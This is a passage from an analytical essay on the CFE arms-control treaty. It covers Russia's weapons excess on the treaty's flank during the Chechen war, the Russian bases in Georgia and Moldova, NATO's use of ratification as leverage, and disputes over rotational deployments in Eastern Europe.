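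In June 1998 the US administration told Congress that Russia and four other former Soviet states were violating the treaty, but that the violations were not "militarily significant", according to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued*. A White House report of March 1999 found that Russia exceeded even the higher interim limits and again called this militarily insignificant for NATO, according to Boese's *Russian Compliance With CFE 'Flank' Limit in Doubt*. Russia wanted the other members to ignore some of the excess because the weapons were unusable. The excess presumably seemed larger to Georgia, whose own limit for ACVs was 220.

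Russia's three-year period for meeting the flank limits ended on 31 May 1999. Russian data of 1 July showed that it exceeded its limits in the smaller flank area by about 260 tanks, 1,500 ACVs and 200 artillery pieces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Not in Compliance With CFE Flank Limits*. Russia was also more than 240 ACVs over its separate limit for the original flank area, though it promised to get rid of some 285 that were not worth repairing. The Association thought the United States and its allies were unlikely to press the matter because they didn't want to endanger the adaptation talks.

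The Association also wrote that Russia's July holdings would have complied with the ACV limit of 2,140 that was due to replace the existing 1,380, because the new limit would not count Russian ACVs in Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. Wilcox concludes from the same data that Russia could not have met even the higher limit, though the war soon made this disagreement irrelevant. The Association could be right only if roughly 740 of the approximately 2,880 vehicles were outside Russia.

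### "Temporary and perforce"

In late summer 1999, Russia began an offensive against Islamist militants in Dagestan that spread into neighbouring Chechnya. In early October, its defence officials admitted that their forces in the Caucasus exceeded the CFE Treaty's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Admits CFE Violation* (1999), foreign ministry spokesman Vladimir Rakhmanin said on 12 October that the deployments were of a "temporary and perforce character", meaning that events had forced them on Russia.

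The United States had rejected the first half of that description four days earlier. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia was "many, many hundreds" of ACVs over the limit, that its ACVs exceeded even the future limit of 2,140, and that this was "not a matter of a temporary deployment" of the kind the treaty provided for. The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999) reprints his remarks. That autumn, Lachowski reports, Russia stated that it exceeded the limits in force by nearly 200 tanks, 2,150 ACVs and 300 artillery pieces. The original treaty's temporary allowance for a single state was 241 ACVs, too few to cover the excess.

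Russia argued that it was fighting terrorists and separatists on its own territory, that the fighting had forced it to send the weapons, and that it would remove them once the situation allowed. On 1 November Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, maintained that Russia was observing the flank agreements but promised that any violations would be temporary. A senior Russian diplomat claimed that the other members had shown "complete understanding".

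The first part has some merit. The limits applied inside Russia's own borders, and a government facing an armed uprising will not leave its infantry without vehicles to stay under a subceiling. But Russia knew about the conflict in Chechnya when it accepted the limits. It agreed to the Flank Document after more than a year of war there, and to the figure of 2,140 only months before the second war began.

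The war also explains less of the excess than Russia implied. Russia was already about 1,500 ACVs over the limit in July, before the offensive, and about 2,150 over in October. If the two figures were counted the same way, about 70 percent of the October excess predated the war. The tank excess fell in those months, from about 260 to under 200.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States had Marine Corps F/A-18s based in Hungary, and Russian inspectors found 22 that had not been declared. Moscow protested but stayed in the adaptation talks. Wilcox suggests that Russia, having overlooked the air campaign, hoped for similar leniency over Chechnya. When Western governments prepared to criticise the war at the Istanbul summit, the Russian foreign ministry said a "time out" might be needed, which one Russian commentator read as a threat not to sign.

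Russia signed the Adapted CFE Agreement and, in the Final Act, reaffirmed its promise to return to the flank limits. General Leonid Ivashov, who ran the defence ministry's international department, afterwards said that the other members had given Russia "the green light" to deal with security in the North Caucasus. But on the day of the signing, President Clinton said he would submit the agreement to the Senate only when Russian forces had "in fact been reduced" to the new flank levels, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Amended Against Background of War in Chechnya* (1999).

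On 15 November, before the summit opened, Georgia's President Eduard Shevardnadze declared that Russia would get none of his country's weapons quota, which ruled out the transfers that the Flank Document had encouraged. Georgia's entire entitlement of 220 ACVs would have covered only about a tenth of the Russian excess, so the refusal mattered more as a statement of sovereignty than as a loss to the Russian army.

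### How much the 1999 allowance would have covered

The table compares the holdings Lachowski lists with the limits in the adapted agreement. A basic temporary deployment would have raised the limits in the smaller flank to 1,453 tanks and 1,820 artillery pieces but left the ACV limit at 2,140.

| Date | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery | Still over the limit after using the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
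| October 1999 | 1,493 | 3,534 | 1,985 | 40 tanks, 1,394 ACVs, 165 artillery pieces |
| July 2000 | 1,442 | 3,017 | 1,857 | 877 ACVs, 37 artillery pieces |
| November 2000 | 1,327 | 2,790 | 1,746 | 650 ACVs |
| May 2001 | 1,304 | 2,246 | 1,609 | 106 ACVs |
| January 2002 | 1,294 | 2,044 | 1,557 | Nothing |

(Lachowski's chapter of the previous year has 3,543 ACVs for October 1999. Someone probably swapped two digits, and 3,534 is slightly closer to the excess that Russia itself stated.)

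In October 1999 the allowance would have covered 153 of the 193 excess tanks, 140 of the 305 excess artillery pieces and none of the 1,394 excess ACVs, or about 15 percent of the excess weapons. The tanks would have been legal by July 2000 and the artillery by November, leaving only the ACVs in breach.

In the March 1999 bargain, Russia gave up its temporary allowance of 241 armoured combat vehicles (ACVs). This was the flexibility it needed most, because an army fighting insurgents in towns and mountains needs many vehicles to carry its infantry. The trade was still defensible, because even with that allowance on top of the new limit, Russia would have been over by 1,153 ACVs in October 1999 and by 409 in November 2000.

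It is harder to judge whether the excess was brief enough to count as temporary. Russia was over the 1999 limits for at least a year and a half, from October 1999 to May 2001. If "temporary" means a few months at most, as the United States read it, no part of the excess would have qualified by the end. On Dunay's reading, the tanks and artillery within the allowance could have stayed as long as Russia kept sending its reports.

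### What Russia let the others see

If the 1999 inspection schedule for a basic deployment had started on 1 October 1999, the other members could have carried out seven special inspections before the treaty's review conference opened in late May 2001.

In November 1999 Russia said it was ready to provide extra information on its forces in the region and to accept additional inspections once it could guarantee the inspectors' safety. In June 2000 it took representatives of OSCE countries on an observation visit to the North Caucasus. It also kept updating its weapons totals, which a state trying to hide a build-up would not do.

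The other members still had trouble trusting Russia's figures. The adapted agreement wasn't in force, but according to Lachowski, Russia arranged its data as if the agreement's higher limits already applied, without fully following the stricter transparency rules that came with them. Wilcox writes that in exchange for the higher flank limits, Russia was to accept ten extra inspections a year at its sites on the flank.

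Russia also moved equipment from beyond the Urals into the treaty area, described it as "temporarily deployed" and didn't properly account for it. Weapons east of the Urals didn't count toward the treaty's limits, so each movement raised questions about Russia's overall totals as well as its flank totals. In 2000 and 2001 other members asked Russia to explain its artillery movements because they suspected it might be exceeding its national limit.

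In January 2001 President Putin announced that the security service would take over operations in Chechnya, and that the army would keep a division of 15,000 there alongside 7,000 internal security troops. The change may also have helped Russia stay within the treaty's ceilings, since personnel carriers belonging to internal security forces didn't count towards them. Putin gave no timetable for the withdrawal, and halted it in early May because of renewed fighting.

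At the review conference a few weeks later, Russia reported that it was only about 100 ACVs over the new limit and pointed to an "obviously tangible tendency" towards compliance. Most delegations welcomed the data but asked for more, including extra inspections to watch the weapons leave. Avis Bohlen, the American representative, said that Russia had to end its "temporary presence" in a way that its partners could "readily understand and verify". According to Boese's *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged*, the exact size of the excess would remain uncertain until the next data exchange in July. On 5 June the State Department's *Boucher Statement on Second Review Conference of CFE Treaty* (2001) declared Russia out of compliance with both the current and the adapted flank limits.

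### Ratification as leverage

NATO's strongest response was to withhold ratification. In December 1999 its foreign ministers said they could envisage the adapted agreement entering into force only if all parties to the treaty complied with its limits. They welcomed Russia's assurance that its non-compliance would be temporary but did not set a date for it to end.

In March 2000 Russia told the Joint Consultative Group that it would comply by reducing its forces to 1,300 tanks, 2,140 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces as the situation in Chechnya stabilised, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pledges CFE Compliance* (2000). Putin added that this would happen "gradually". These were the limits in the unratified agreement. The legal limit for ACVs was still 1,380, but Clinton had also tied ratification to the adapted levels, so both sides were now negotiating over the higher limit.

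Russia announced in Vienna in December 2001 that it had met its obligations. General Sergei Burutin of the defence ministry said the following month that Russia had 1,300 tanks, 2,140 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces on the flank on 1 January 2002, according to Interfax's *Russia fulfils obligations under adapted CFE treaty* (2002). These figures exactly match the limits, and Lachowski's figures for the same month are lower in all three categories, so the general was probably quoting the ceilings instead of the actual count.

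NATO checked Russia's claim for about six months. In July 2002 its members told Russia that they accepted it, despite some remaining uncertainties (Boese 2002, *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More*). They had found no evidence that Russia was over the adapted limits, but its 2,044 ACVs still exceeded the limit legally in force by 664. NATO's choice was sensible, because insisting on the lower limit would have meant enforcing one it had already agreed to abolish. However, it also gave Russia the higher limit even though the agreement granting it was not in force.

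Burutin said that nothing could now prevent the NATO countries from ratifying the adapted treaty. NATO countries still refused because Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova. In the *Prague Summit Declaration* (2002), NATO welcomed the "significant results" on the flank and said that fulfilling the promises on Georgia and Moldova would create the conditions for ratification.

At Istanbul, Clinton said he would not submit the agreement for ratification until Russia met the flank limits, but he did not promise to submit it afterwards. Russia could still feel cheated, since his statement had named only the flank. But the allies had raised Georgia and Moldova alongside the flank at the 2001 conference, so the second condition was no surprise. Russia had cut its reported ACVs by 1,490 since October 1999 and received no ratification in return.

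In January 2002, Russia declared an end to its long excess of weapons in the North Caucasus, which it had called temporary. At the same time, it reportedly proposed stricter rules on temporary NATO deployments near its borders.

### Would a larger exception have contained the breach?

If the agreement had allowed the exceptional amount of 723 ACVs in the flank, Russia's limit would have been 2,863. Russia would still have exceeded that limit by 671 in October 1999 and by 154 in July 2000. Its November 2000 holdings would have been the first within the limit. To make the whole deployment legal, an exception would have had to let Russia exceed the subceiling by 1,394 ACVs, or 65 percent.

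The exception written for Chechnya would also have affected Russia's neighbours in peacetime. Because one subceiling covered both the Leningrad and the North Caucasus districts, Russia could have used it to send vehicles towards Norway. The text set no end date and left the host to judge the circumstances, so Russia would have decided when the emergency was over.

A reasonable argument for a legal exception is that Russia broke the limit anyway, and an exception would at least have made notices and regular inspections compulsory instead of voluntary. This might have settled the doubts about Russia's figures. But inspectors would have been most useful in the war zone, where Russia could have delayed them by claiming force majeure. It had already said that extra inspections would have to wait until it could guarantee the inspectors' safety.

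If the excess had been legal, NATO would also have lost its leverage. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from that leverage and how much from the course of the war. The largest drop between two reports, 544 ACVs, came in the six months before the review conference, which suggests that diplomacy mattered. But Putin's plan to shrink the force in Chechnya came in the same six months and could also explain the drop.

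On balance, a larger exception would mostly have legalized Russia's breach, but a small one might have been worthwhile. An allowance of 241 ACVs, with the usual inspections, would have covered the excess of May 2001 and given Russia a reason to declare the last stage of its withdrawal properly. It would not have covered the thousand or more extra vehicles at the start.

The limit seemed to restrain Russia a little once the excess was gone. After Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007, a senior military official said that Russia had deployed two mountain brigades in the North Caucasus outside the flank limits, according to *CFE Treaty Frozen but Russia Ready for Talks* in The Moscow Times.

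## Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova

Russia's tanks and troops in Georgia and Moldova were on foreign territory, so unlike its excess weapons in the North Caucasus, they needed the host government's consent. They were left over from the Soviet army, and some had taken part in the separatist conflicts of the early 1990s. At Istanbul in November 1999, Georgia agreed to host some of the Russian weapons as a basic temporary deployment. Moldova refused to host a temporary deployment of any size.

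### Consent to weapons but not to soldiers

Article I of the adapted treaty normally required the host's advance and continuing consent to foreign weapons. In the OSCE's copy, Article XIII applied this requirement to every kind of foreign presence: weapons within the ordinary ceiling, weapons in transit, exercises and temporary deployments.

The rule in the adapted agreement's new Article I covered only weapons. Article IV of the 1990 treaty had covered stationed forces in general, but the adapted agreement replaced it with an article that has no clause on stationing. Russia could have satisfied the new Article I by taking every tank, ACV and gun out of Moldova, even if it left 1,000 soldiers with rifles and lorries. General international law would still have required Moldova's consent to the soldiers, but the treaty's notices and inspections were designed to track heavy weapons.

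The rule also allowed no time for foreign troops to withdraw. Once a host ended its consent, their weapons were in breach the same day, although a garrison with 150 tanks needs months to move. A host that wanted an orderly departure therefore had to keep consenting while the troops prepared to leave, and trust that they were actually doing so.

### What Georgia agreed to

Georgia and Russia issued a joint statement on 17 November 1999, two days before the adapted agreement. It is the last annex to the Final Act in the OSCE's Istanbul document, and its main terms were:

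- By the end of 2000, Russia would cut its weapons in Georgia to at most 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces.
- By the same date, it would remove its weapons from the bases at Vaziani and Gudauta and from the repair works in Tbilisi. It would disband the two bases by 1 July 2001.
- Georgia "undertakes to grant" Russia the right to a basic temporary deployment at two other bases, Batumi and Akhalkalaki.
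- During 2000, the two governments would finish negotiating the "duration and modalities" of those two bases.

The three numbers are those of the basic temporary deployment, but the joint statement applied them to all the Russian equipment in Georgia. Article VII let a host exceed its ceiling by 153 tanks, while the joint statement limited Russia to 153 tanks in total. If Georgia had 100 tanks of its own, the treaty alone would have let it host 273 Russian ones, 120 under its ceiling of 220 and 153 above it. The arrangement also let President Shevardnadze keep his promise that Russia would get none of Georgia's quota, because Georgia could fill its own ceiling and still lawfully host the Russian tanks.

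The statement's weak point was that Georgia promised to grant the deployment before the two sides had agreed how long it would last. The statement also made no provision for the talks failing. Russia did not promise to close the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases. The Arms Control Association describes the planned talks as negotiations to vacate them, which is what Georgia wanted but goes further than the statement's text.

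### Bargaining over two bases

Russia took its heavy weapons out of Vaziani and Gudauta roughly on time. According to Wilcox, it began in August 2000, sent equipment out by rail and sea, and scrapped some of it in Tbilisi. The United States, Britain and an OSCE fund helped pay for the withdrawal. The last trainload left Gudauta in late December.

In October 2000 Russia moved 76 ACVs from Akhalkalaki to its base at Gyumri in Armenia, which reduced the number of Russian vehicles in Georgia but not in the Caucasus. Turkey complained that the transfer violated the treaty. Russia and Armenia answered that the vehicles would stay under Russian control.

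The talks on Batumi and Akhalkalaki missed their deadline. Wilcox and the Eurasia Daily Monitor, a Jamestown Foundation publication that is very critical of Moscow, record these Russian positions:

| Date | How long Russia wanted to keep the bases |
|---|---|
| By mid-2001 | 15 to 25 years |
| Early 2003 | 10 to 11 years |
| June 2004 | 7 years |
| November 2004 | 11 years, with hints that 8 might do |

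In 2003 a Russian deputy foreign minister said that closing the bases in Georgia would take 10 or 11 years "for financial reasons". He said that soldiers withdrawn from Germany had spent the winter in inhuman conditions, and complained that Georgia was offering only three and a half years. Money was probably not the main obstacle, although the troops did need housing. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Repudiates Istanbul Commitments in JCG Meetings* reports that Russia was still seeking hundreds of millions of dollars for the move in November 2004. Six months later it settled for a joint search for outside funding to cover transport.

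The Russian and Georgian foreign ministers settled the withdrawal in a joint statement on 30 May 2005. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Breakthrough in Georgia-Russia Negotiations on Troop Withdrawal* sets out the timetable. At least 40 armoured vehicles, including 20 tanks, had to leave by September 2005. Heavy weapons had to be out of Akhalkalaki by the end of 2006 and all troops by October 2007, or by the end of that year if the weather was bad. Batumi would close during 2008. Until then the bases would work in "withdrawal mode", with less training and more packing, and Georgia would let in extra Russian specialists to help. It would also admit spare parts for the departing equipment, according to Civil.ge's *Russo-Georgian Joint Declaration*.

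The statement was not legally binding, so the two sides needed further agreements, which they signed on 31 March 2006 (Socor 2006, *Agreements Signed on Russian Military Withdrawal from Georgia*). Russia finished leaving both bases in 2007, a year early.

The withdrawal period agreed in May 2005 ran to the end of 2008, about three and a half years, which was the length Georgia had offered in 2003. Russia still benefited from the dispute, because its bases remained for almost eight years after Istanbul while the two sides disagreed over how long they should stay.

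### Gudauta and the 2008 war

The Russian base at Gudauta was in Abkhazia, which separatists controlled, so Georgia could not check what was happening there. Russia said it had closed the base. Georgia disagreed, pointing to about 300 Russian soldiers still stationed there, whom Russia called peacekeepers.

Calling the Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova peacekeepers did not bring them under the adapted treaty's exemption for peace operations because, as Wilcox notes, they had no UN or OSCE mandate. But if the soldiers at Gudauta had no heavy weapons, they needed no exemption. In that case, the stronger ground for complaint was Russia's promise to disband the base, which was in the joint statement rather than the treaty. The 2005 statement left the matter to a German-led inspection.

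In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia then recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, Georgia's other breakaway region, as independent states and signed agreements with their authorities for long-term bases, including one at Gudauta. No other member of the CFE Treaty recognised either region. Russia held that its forces now had the host's consent, while the other members still regarded Georgia as the host, and Georgia did not consent. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty eight months before the war, so Georgia could not use CFE inspections to press its case.

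### Moldova's refusal

In a one-sentence annex to the Final Act, Moldova renounced the right to receive a temporary deployment because its constitution bans foreign military forces from its territory. The annex does not use the word "neutrality", the reason Moldova gave in 1996 for rejecting even a temporary deployment. The constitutional ban went further than the renunciation because it also kept the government from consenting to foreign weapons within the ordinary ceiling.

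General Ivashov claimed that the Moldovans accepted the wording on Russian troops only after other delegations stepped in, while the Georgians needed no persuasion.

In the CFE Final Act, the treaty's members welcomed Russia's commitment to withdraw or destroy its treaty-limited weapons in Moldova by the end of 2001. In the summit declaration, all the OSCE's leaders welcomed Russia's commitment to withdraw its forces from Moldova completely by the end of 2002. The Final Act also refers to this second commitment, because Russia made the first "in the context of" it.

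Russia kept the first promise. Its forces were in Transnistria, a breakaway strip along the Ukrainian border, where the separatist authorities obstructed the removal of weapons. In January 2000 they had turned away a Spanish-led CFE inspection team because Moldovan officials were escorting it. After the OSCE committed to pay, Russia destroyed or removed 108 tanks, 131 ACVs and 125 artillery pieces in July and August 2001. In September it agreed to reduce Transnistria's debt, and the obstruction stopped. By November Russia had announced that the weapons were gone, and its foreign ministry described the remaining work as "outside the context of CFE".

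The troops and the ammunition remained. The depot at Cobasna in northern Transnistria held about 40,000 tonnes of Soviet ammunition. Between 2001 and 2004, about 22,000 tonnes were removed or destroyed in controlled explosions under OSCE supervision, and then Russia blocked the process, according to *Cobasna, între risc real și „Hiroshima” inventată*, an article in the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă. Moldova's intelligence services now estimate that about 14,000 tonnes remain, most of it past its expiry date. The earlier estimate was about 20,000 tonnes, but the lower figure doesn't prove that Russia has removed anything since. OSCE inspectors last entered the depot in 2006, according to *Na mapách Podněstří nenajdete, přesto má armádu, pasy i měnu*, an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz.

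Russia has changed its terms for leaving several times. In November 2004 it told the Joint Consultative Group that it would not remove more ammunition without progress on a political settlement in Transnistria. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, the settlement plan Russia had proposed a year earlier would have kept its troops there until at least 2020. In May 2026 Alexei Polishchuk, a Russian foreign ministry official, again ruled out a withdrawal without progress on a settlement. He said the soldiers had two tasks, keeping the peace and guarding the ammunition (Point.md, *Ministerul de Externe al Rusiei a numit condițiile pentru a discuta retragerea*, 2026). The second task would no longer be needed if Russia let the OSCE finish the removal work that Russia interrupted in 2004.

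President Zelensky estimated in February 2025 that 1,000 to 1,500 Russian soldiers remained in Transnistria. In December 2026, sixteen countries at a defence meeting in Slovenia backed Moldova's demand that they leave unconditionally, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moldova's call for Russian troop withdrawal from Transnistria included in regional defense*. Russia's deadline to withdraw had passed almost 24 years earlier.

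### Was withdrawal a condition of ratification?

Moldova wanted to make its ratification conditional on Russian withdrawal even before the Istanbul summit. In October 1999 the Russian foreign ministry called the idea counterproductive and predicted that no other member would support it. At its Prague summit in 2002, NATO tied ratification to Russian withdrawal from both Georgia and Moldova.

The allies' strongest argument concerned consent. In 2005 NATO's secretary general welcomed the agreement on the Georgian bases as a step towards resolving "questions of compliance" with Article IV, the consent clause of the 1990 treaty. That clause was in force and didn't depend on any promise made at Istanbul. Ratifying a new treaty with a stricter consent rule while Russia kept troops in Georgia and Moldova against their wishes would have damaged the rule from the start. NATO also had little else to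 bargain with, because the Joint Consultative Group worked by consensus and Russia sat on it. Wilcox cites a report that Russia pressed the group's Armenian chairman in 2003 to withhold a routine letter on the group's work because the letter would have mentioned Russia's non-compliance.

Russia told the Joint Consultative Group in November 2004 that its bases were a bilateral matter with each host and that the United States was using the link between ratification and withdrawal to pursue its own interests in the former Soviet Union. Deputy foreign minister Vladimir Chizhov described the withdrawal promises as voluntary political commitments without legal force. Russia also argued that it had done everything the CFE Treaty required, because its heavy weapons had left Moldova and those in Georgia were down to the agreed numbers.

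The argument that Russia's military presence was a bilateral matter is partly right about Georgia. The two governments had agreed to settle the length of the stay between themselves, so Russia could fairly argue that NATO had no say in whether it lasted three years or eleven. But their joint statement opens by citing a Joint Consultative Group decision on adapting the treaty, and all thirty treaty members welcomed the statement in the Final Act, so it is hard to see it as a purely private arrangement.

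Russia's argument about legal force is better, but it proves less than Russia wanted. The Final Act doesn't make ratification conditional on withdrawal. The members undertook to move "expeditiously" towards ratification while taking into account the importance of fully implementing the existing treaty. Critics of Russia who treat the condition as part of the 1999 texts therefore overstate the case. But no state has to ratify a treaty it has signed, so the allies needed no legal basis for waiting. Russia's own negotiators weren't consistent on this point. Vladislav Chernov, who later represented Russia in the Joint Consultative Group, wrote in 2002 that the political obligations were "part of a package" with the adapted treaty.

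NATO allies disagreed about how hard to press Russia. In November 2004 the American representative insisted on linking ratification to Russia's troop withdrawals, while the European Union didn't speak. Eurasia Daily Monitor attributes this silence to several members, led by Germany, that wanted to make concessions and ratify the treaty.

Russia wanted the adapted treaty in force so that it could limit forces in the Baltic states, and the allies' delay in ratifying it gave Russia a reason to settle with Georgia in 2005. Georgia was also pushing hard by then, so NATO's contribution is difficult to separate out. In Moldova, the delay achieved little after 2001. It also kept the stricter rule on consent from taking effect, along with the notices that would have shown whether a host still agreed. On balance, the allies' position was justified in 2002, when Russia was still removing equipment and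 might have gone further. It was harder to defend by 2007, when Russia was leaving the last bases it had agreed to give up in Georgia and NATO still offered nothing in return.

### Cover for leaving and cover for staying

The allowance of 153 tanks could have served either side's purpose in Georgia. In 2001 Russia would have used it to keep two bases for up to 25 years. After 2005 it could have kept the last Russian tanks lawful until trains removed them. Eurasia Daily Monitor expected Georgia to authorise a temporary deployment for this purpose, though the 2005 statement didn't mention one. Under Article VII both cases would have had the same numbers, the same two-monthly updates and no end date. The difference came from the two governments' other written commitments, including departure dates for particular bases, early withdrawal of some vehicles to show whether Russia intended to leave,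 and limits on training.

Moldova's refusal to accept temporary deployments had an advantage over Georgia's consent. Russia could claim that Georgia had accepted its presence at Batumi and Akhalkalaki and that only the length of its stay was in dispute, but it could not claim this about Moldova. Russian heavy weapons also left Moldova six years before the last ones left Georgia's two bases, without Moldova granting anything.

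Neither Moldova's refusal of temporary deployments nor Georgia's consent to them removed Russian troops from territory the host didn't control. The troops stayed in Transnistria and at Gudauta, a base Russia had promised to leave. The two bases that Russia closed under the 2005 deal were in territory that Georgia governed by then, where it could have made them very difficult to supply. Moldova would probably have been wrong to consent, because it couldn't have enforced an end date in Transnistria. Georgia had more to gain from a deal, but it should have insisted on a default end date. If the joint statement had ended Russia's right to stay at Batumi and Akhalkalaki at the end of 2002 unless both sides agreed on a longer term, Russia would have been the one that needed the talks to succeed.

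## Rotating American and NATO forces in Eastern Europe since 2005

Romania and Bulgaria, unlike Georgia and Moldova, wanted the foreign troops on their soil. The United States signed agreements on the use of bases with Romania in December 2005 and Bulgaria in April 2006. Nobody could seriously dispute the hosts' consent, so the argument with Russia was about how many soldiers would come and for how long. The United States planned to rotate parts of a brigade stationed in Germany through the two countries. Each soldier's stay would be short, but American troops could be there for decades.

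### Part of a brigade in two countries

Lachowski reports that Russia persistently claimed the United States would station 5,000 troops, about a full brigade, in each country. The United States said it would deploy less than a brigade, too small a force to count as the "substantial combat forces" NATO had promised in 1997 not to station permanently.

President Putin cited the deployments at the Munich Security Conference in February 2007 to support his view that the CFE Treaty was in "pitiable condition" (CACI Analyst, 2008). The following month, Russia asked the United States in the Joint Consultative Group for a legal justification of the deployments.

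In its answer of May 2007, the United States relied on the original treaty's outdated groups, which still placed Bulgaria and Romania in the east although both had joined NATO in 2004. American tanks in Bulgaria therefore counted as western weapons in an eastern-group country. The American delegation argued that nothing in the treaty prohibited this if the host agreed and each group stayed within its ceilings. The only restriction it recognised was Article V, which allows temporary deployments above the flank limits only between members of the same group. On that reading the United States couldn't have used the allowance of 153 tanks in Bulgaria, but it didn't need it because its weapons fitted under the ordinary limits.

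At the extraordinary conference in Vienna that June, Russia said that the deployments broke both Article V and the 1997 pledge, and that NATO's enlargement had put the western group over its flank limits. The second claim held only if Bulgaria and Romania counted as western. They evidently didn't yet, since Russia was itself asking for them to be moved into the western group. Russia had a better point that the arrangement was absurd, since Bulgarian tanks that would fight for NATO counted as eastern.

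The United States, Bulgaria and Romania denied any violation, and the conference ended without a document. On its last day Anatoly Antonov, the head of the Russian delegation, said suspension of the treaty was "closer", the Arms Control Association reported.

Russia alleged in 2007 that the pledge had been violated, but by 2009 it was less certain. In a leaked cable, US Embassy Moscow (2009) reported that Russian officials weren't sure whether the American bases held "substantial combat forces", but feared that they might in future. This is a reasonable worry, but not the violation Russia had alleged.

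### Forty-one tanks and forty-two days

Russia had been asking NATO to clarify the phrase since March 2007, and in 2008 it proposed its own definition, set at one combat brigade. In talks that year, Antonov complained that the American draft promised only to "consider" a definition, according to a US State Department cable (2008). He wanted the two governments to agree on one.

Russia asked for the definition again in May 2009, in a twelve-point paper on saving the CFE Treaty. The proposed package also included firm guarantees of ratification by NATO's members and an end to the subceilings on Russia's flank. Other flank states, such as Norway and Turkey, would have kept their tighter limits, which let them exceed their ceilings only by the basic amount. Lachowski thought the definition looked easier to settle than the flank issue.

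According to *How Russian Violations of the 1997 Founding Act Influence NATO-Russia Relations*, by Dyner, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2018) at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Russia took the limit in 1998 and 1999 to be one brigade in each new member state, and the allies indirectly accepted this during the adaptation talks. In 2008 and 2009 Russia proposed a limit of one brigade for all the new members combined. Twelve countries had joined NATO since 1997, so this would have cut the possible total from twelve brigades to one.

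On 4 December 2009 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave NATO's ministers a draft treaty. The US Mission to NATO's *Cablegate* (2009) contains the full English text. Article 4 would have barred Russia and the sixteen countries that were in NATO in May 1997 from permanently stationing substantial combat forces in other European states, beyond those already there on 27 May 1997. A force counted as substantial if it was a brigade or larger, or had more than 41 tanks, 188 ACVs or 90 artillery pieces. The draft set similar limits for aircraft and helicopters.

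The article also defined "permanent", which no earlier text had done, to include any temporary deployment that lasted "more than 42 days during the calendar year". The adapted agreement had used the 42-day threshold only to reclassify exercises, but under Lavrov's draft a deployment that exceeded it would have been a breach.

The wording would have been hard to apply to rotating forces. The article refers to a state's "forces", not to any particular unit, so it makes more sense to add the stays together, and NATO then couldn't have avoided the limit by rotating units. If each unit had its own 42 days, nine brigades could have covered the whole year in turn. Even with the stays added together, counting by calendar year left a smaller gap, because a brigade that arrived on 20 November could have stayed until 11 February, or 84 days, without breaking the rule in either year.

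Other parts of Article 4 favored Russia. Its troops in Moldova had been there in 1997, so the draft would have allowed them to stay. (Poland, which joined NATO in 1999, could also have permanently stationed a brigade in Lithuania, though this was probably an oversight.) Article 4 allowed larger deployments "in exceptional cases" to counter a threat, but only with the consent of every party. If Estonia had feared a Russian attack and asked for an American brigade, Russia could have blocked the deployment.

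### Why NATO left the offer alone

The American mission in Brussels called the proposal "clearly a non-starter for Allies". It advised Washington to reply that Russia should comply with existing treaties before suggesting new ones. It also suspected that Russia hoped to divide the alliance, because Germany, France, Italy and Spain had said they could consider discussing a related Russian draft, President Medvedev's European Security Treaty, in the NATO-Russia Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Drafts European Security Pact*, NATO's secretary general said later that month that he saw no need for a new agreement like the one Medvedev proposed.

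Yuriy Gorlach, a Russian foreign ministry official, told American diplomats that he was surprised anyone found Article 4 provocative. US Embassy Moscow's *NATO-Russia Draft Treaty* (2009) records his argument that the article only made the Founding Act's commitment legally binding. He listed the temporary American deployments to Bulgaria and Romania among Russia's concerns, along with NATO's air patrols over the Baltic states.

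The Founding Act had left temporary deployments open, while Lavrov's draft would have limited a brigade to 42 days a year and given Russia a veto over anything longer. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, went further, telling the newspaper Kommersant that the definition of restricted forces could cover the "permanent or temporary" deployment of a brigade. Space War's *Russia wants deal with NATO on troop deployment caps*, which relays the interview, also quotes a NATO source who doubted there would be a deal because the two sides hadn't agreed on a number of troops.

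Nassauer, a German journalist who wrote on security policy, lists further reasons in *The 2009 Lavrov Treaty* (2016), though he warns that the leaked cables give only a limited view. NATO was then extending Eagle Guardian, its plan for defending Poland, to the Baltic states, and some allies thought Russia wanted to block the extension. Others believed settling the definition separately would weaken their leverage over Russia on the adapted CFE agreement. Nassauer thinks the draft's other main idea, a legal duty to consult in a crisis, deserved consideration.

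Critics of Russia also saw a tactical purpose in its request for a joint definition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian President Medvedev Submits Draft Security Architecture Treaty* argues that Moscow wanted the definition so that it could restrict any future deployments in Central Europe and the Baltic states. The Egmont Institute (2013), a Belgian think tank, calls the proposed limits very low.

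NATO was right to refuse this text, but it could have made a counter-offer. The definition Russia had used in 1998 and 1999, one brigade per new member, would have left room for everything NATO did in the region until 2022. Lavrov's draft was a poor starting point, and in 2009 most allies saw no need to station brigades in the east. They may have preferred a vague phrase because it left the decision to them. After 2014, this vagueness led to long arguments among the allies.

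### "Continuous" and "rotational"

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NATO agreed on a "continuous, rotational presence" in the east at its summits in Wales that September and in Warsaw in July 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Warsaw Summit* describes the wider change as a renewed focus on defending territory. NATO deployed four multinational battlegroups of about 1,000 soldiers each, led by Britain in Estonia, Canada in Latvia, Germany in Lithuania and the United States in Poland. Each contingent stayed for some months, trained with the host's army and handed over to the next.

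From early 2017 the United States also rotated armoured brigades through Europe under separate agreements with the host countries. Each brigade stayed for about nine months, and its units moved between Germany, Poland, the Baltic states, Romania and Bulgaria.

Calling the deployments both "continuous" and "rotational" was a compromise between Poland and the Baltic states, which wanted permanent bases, and other allies, including Germany, which wanted to respect the Founding Act. The hosts had a promise that there would be no gap, and the other allies could say that nobody was permanently stationed there.

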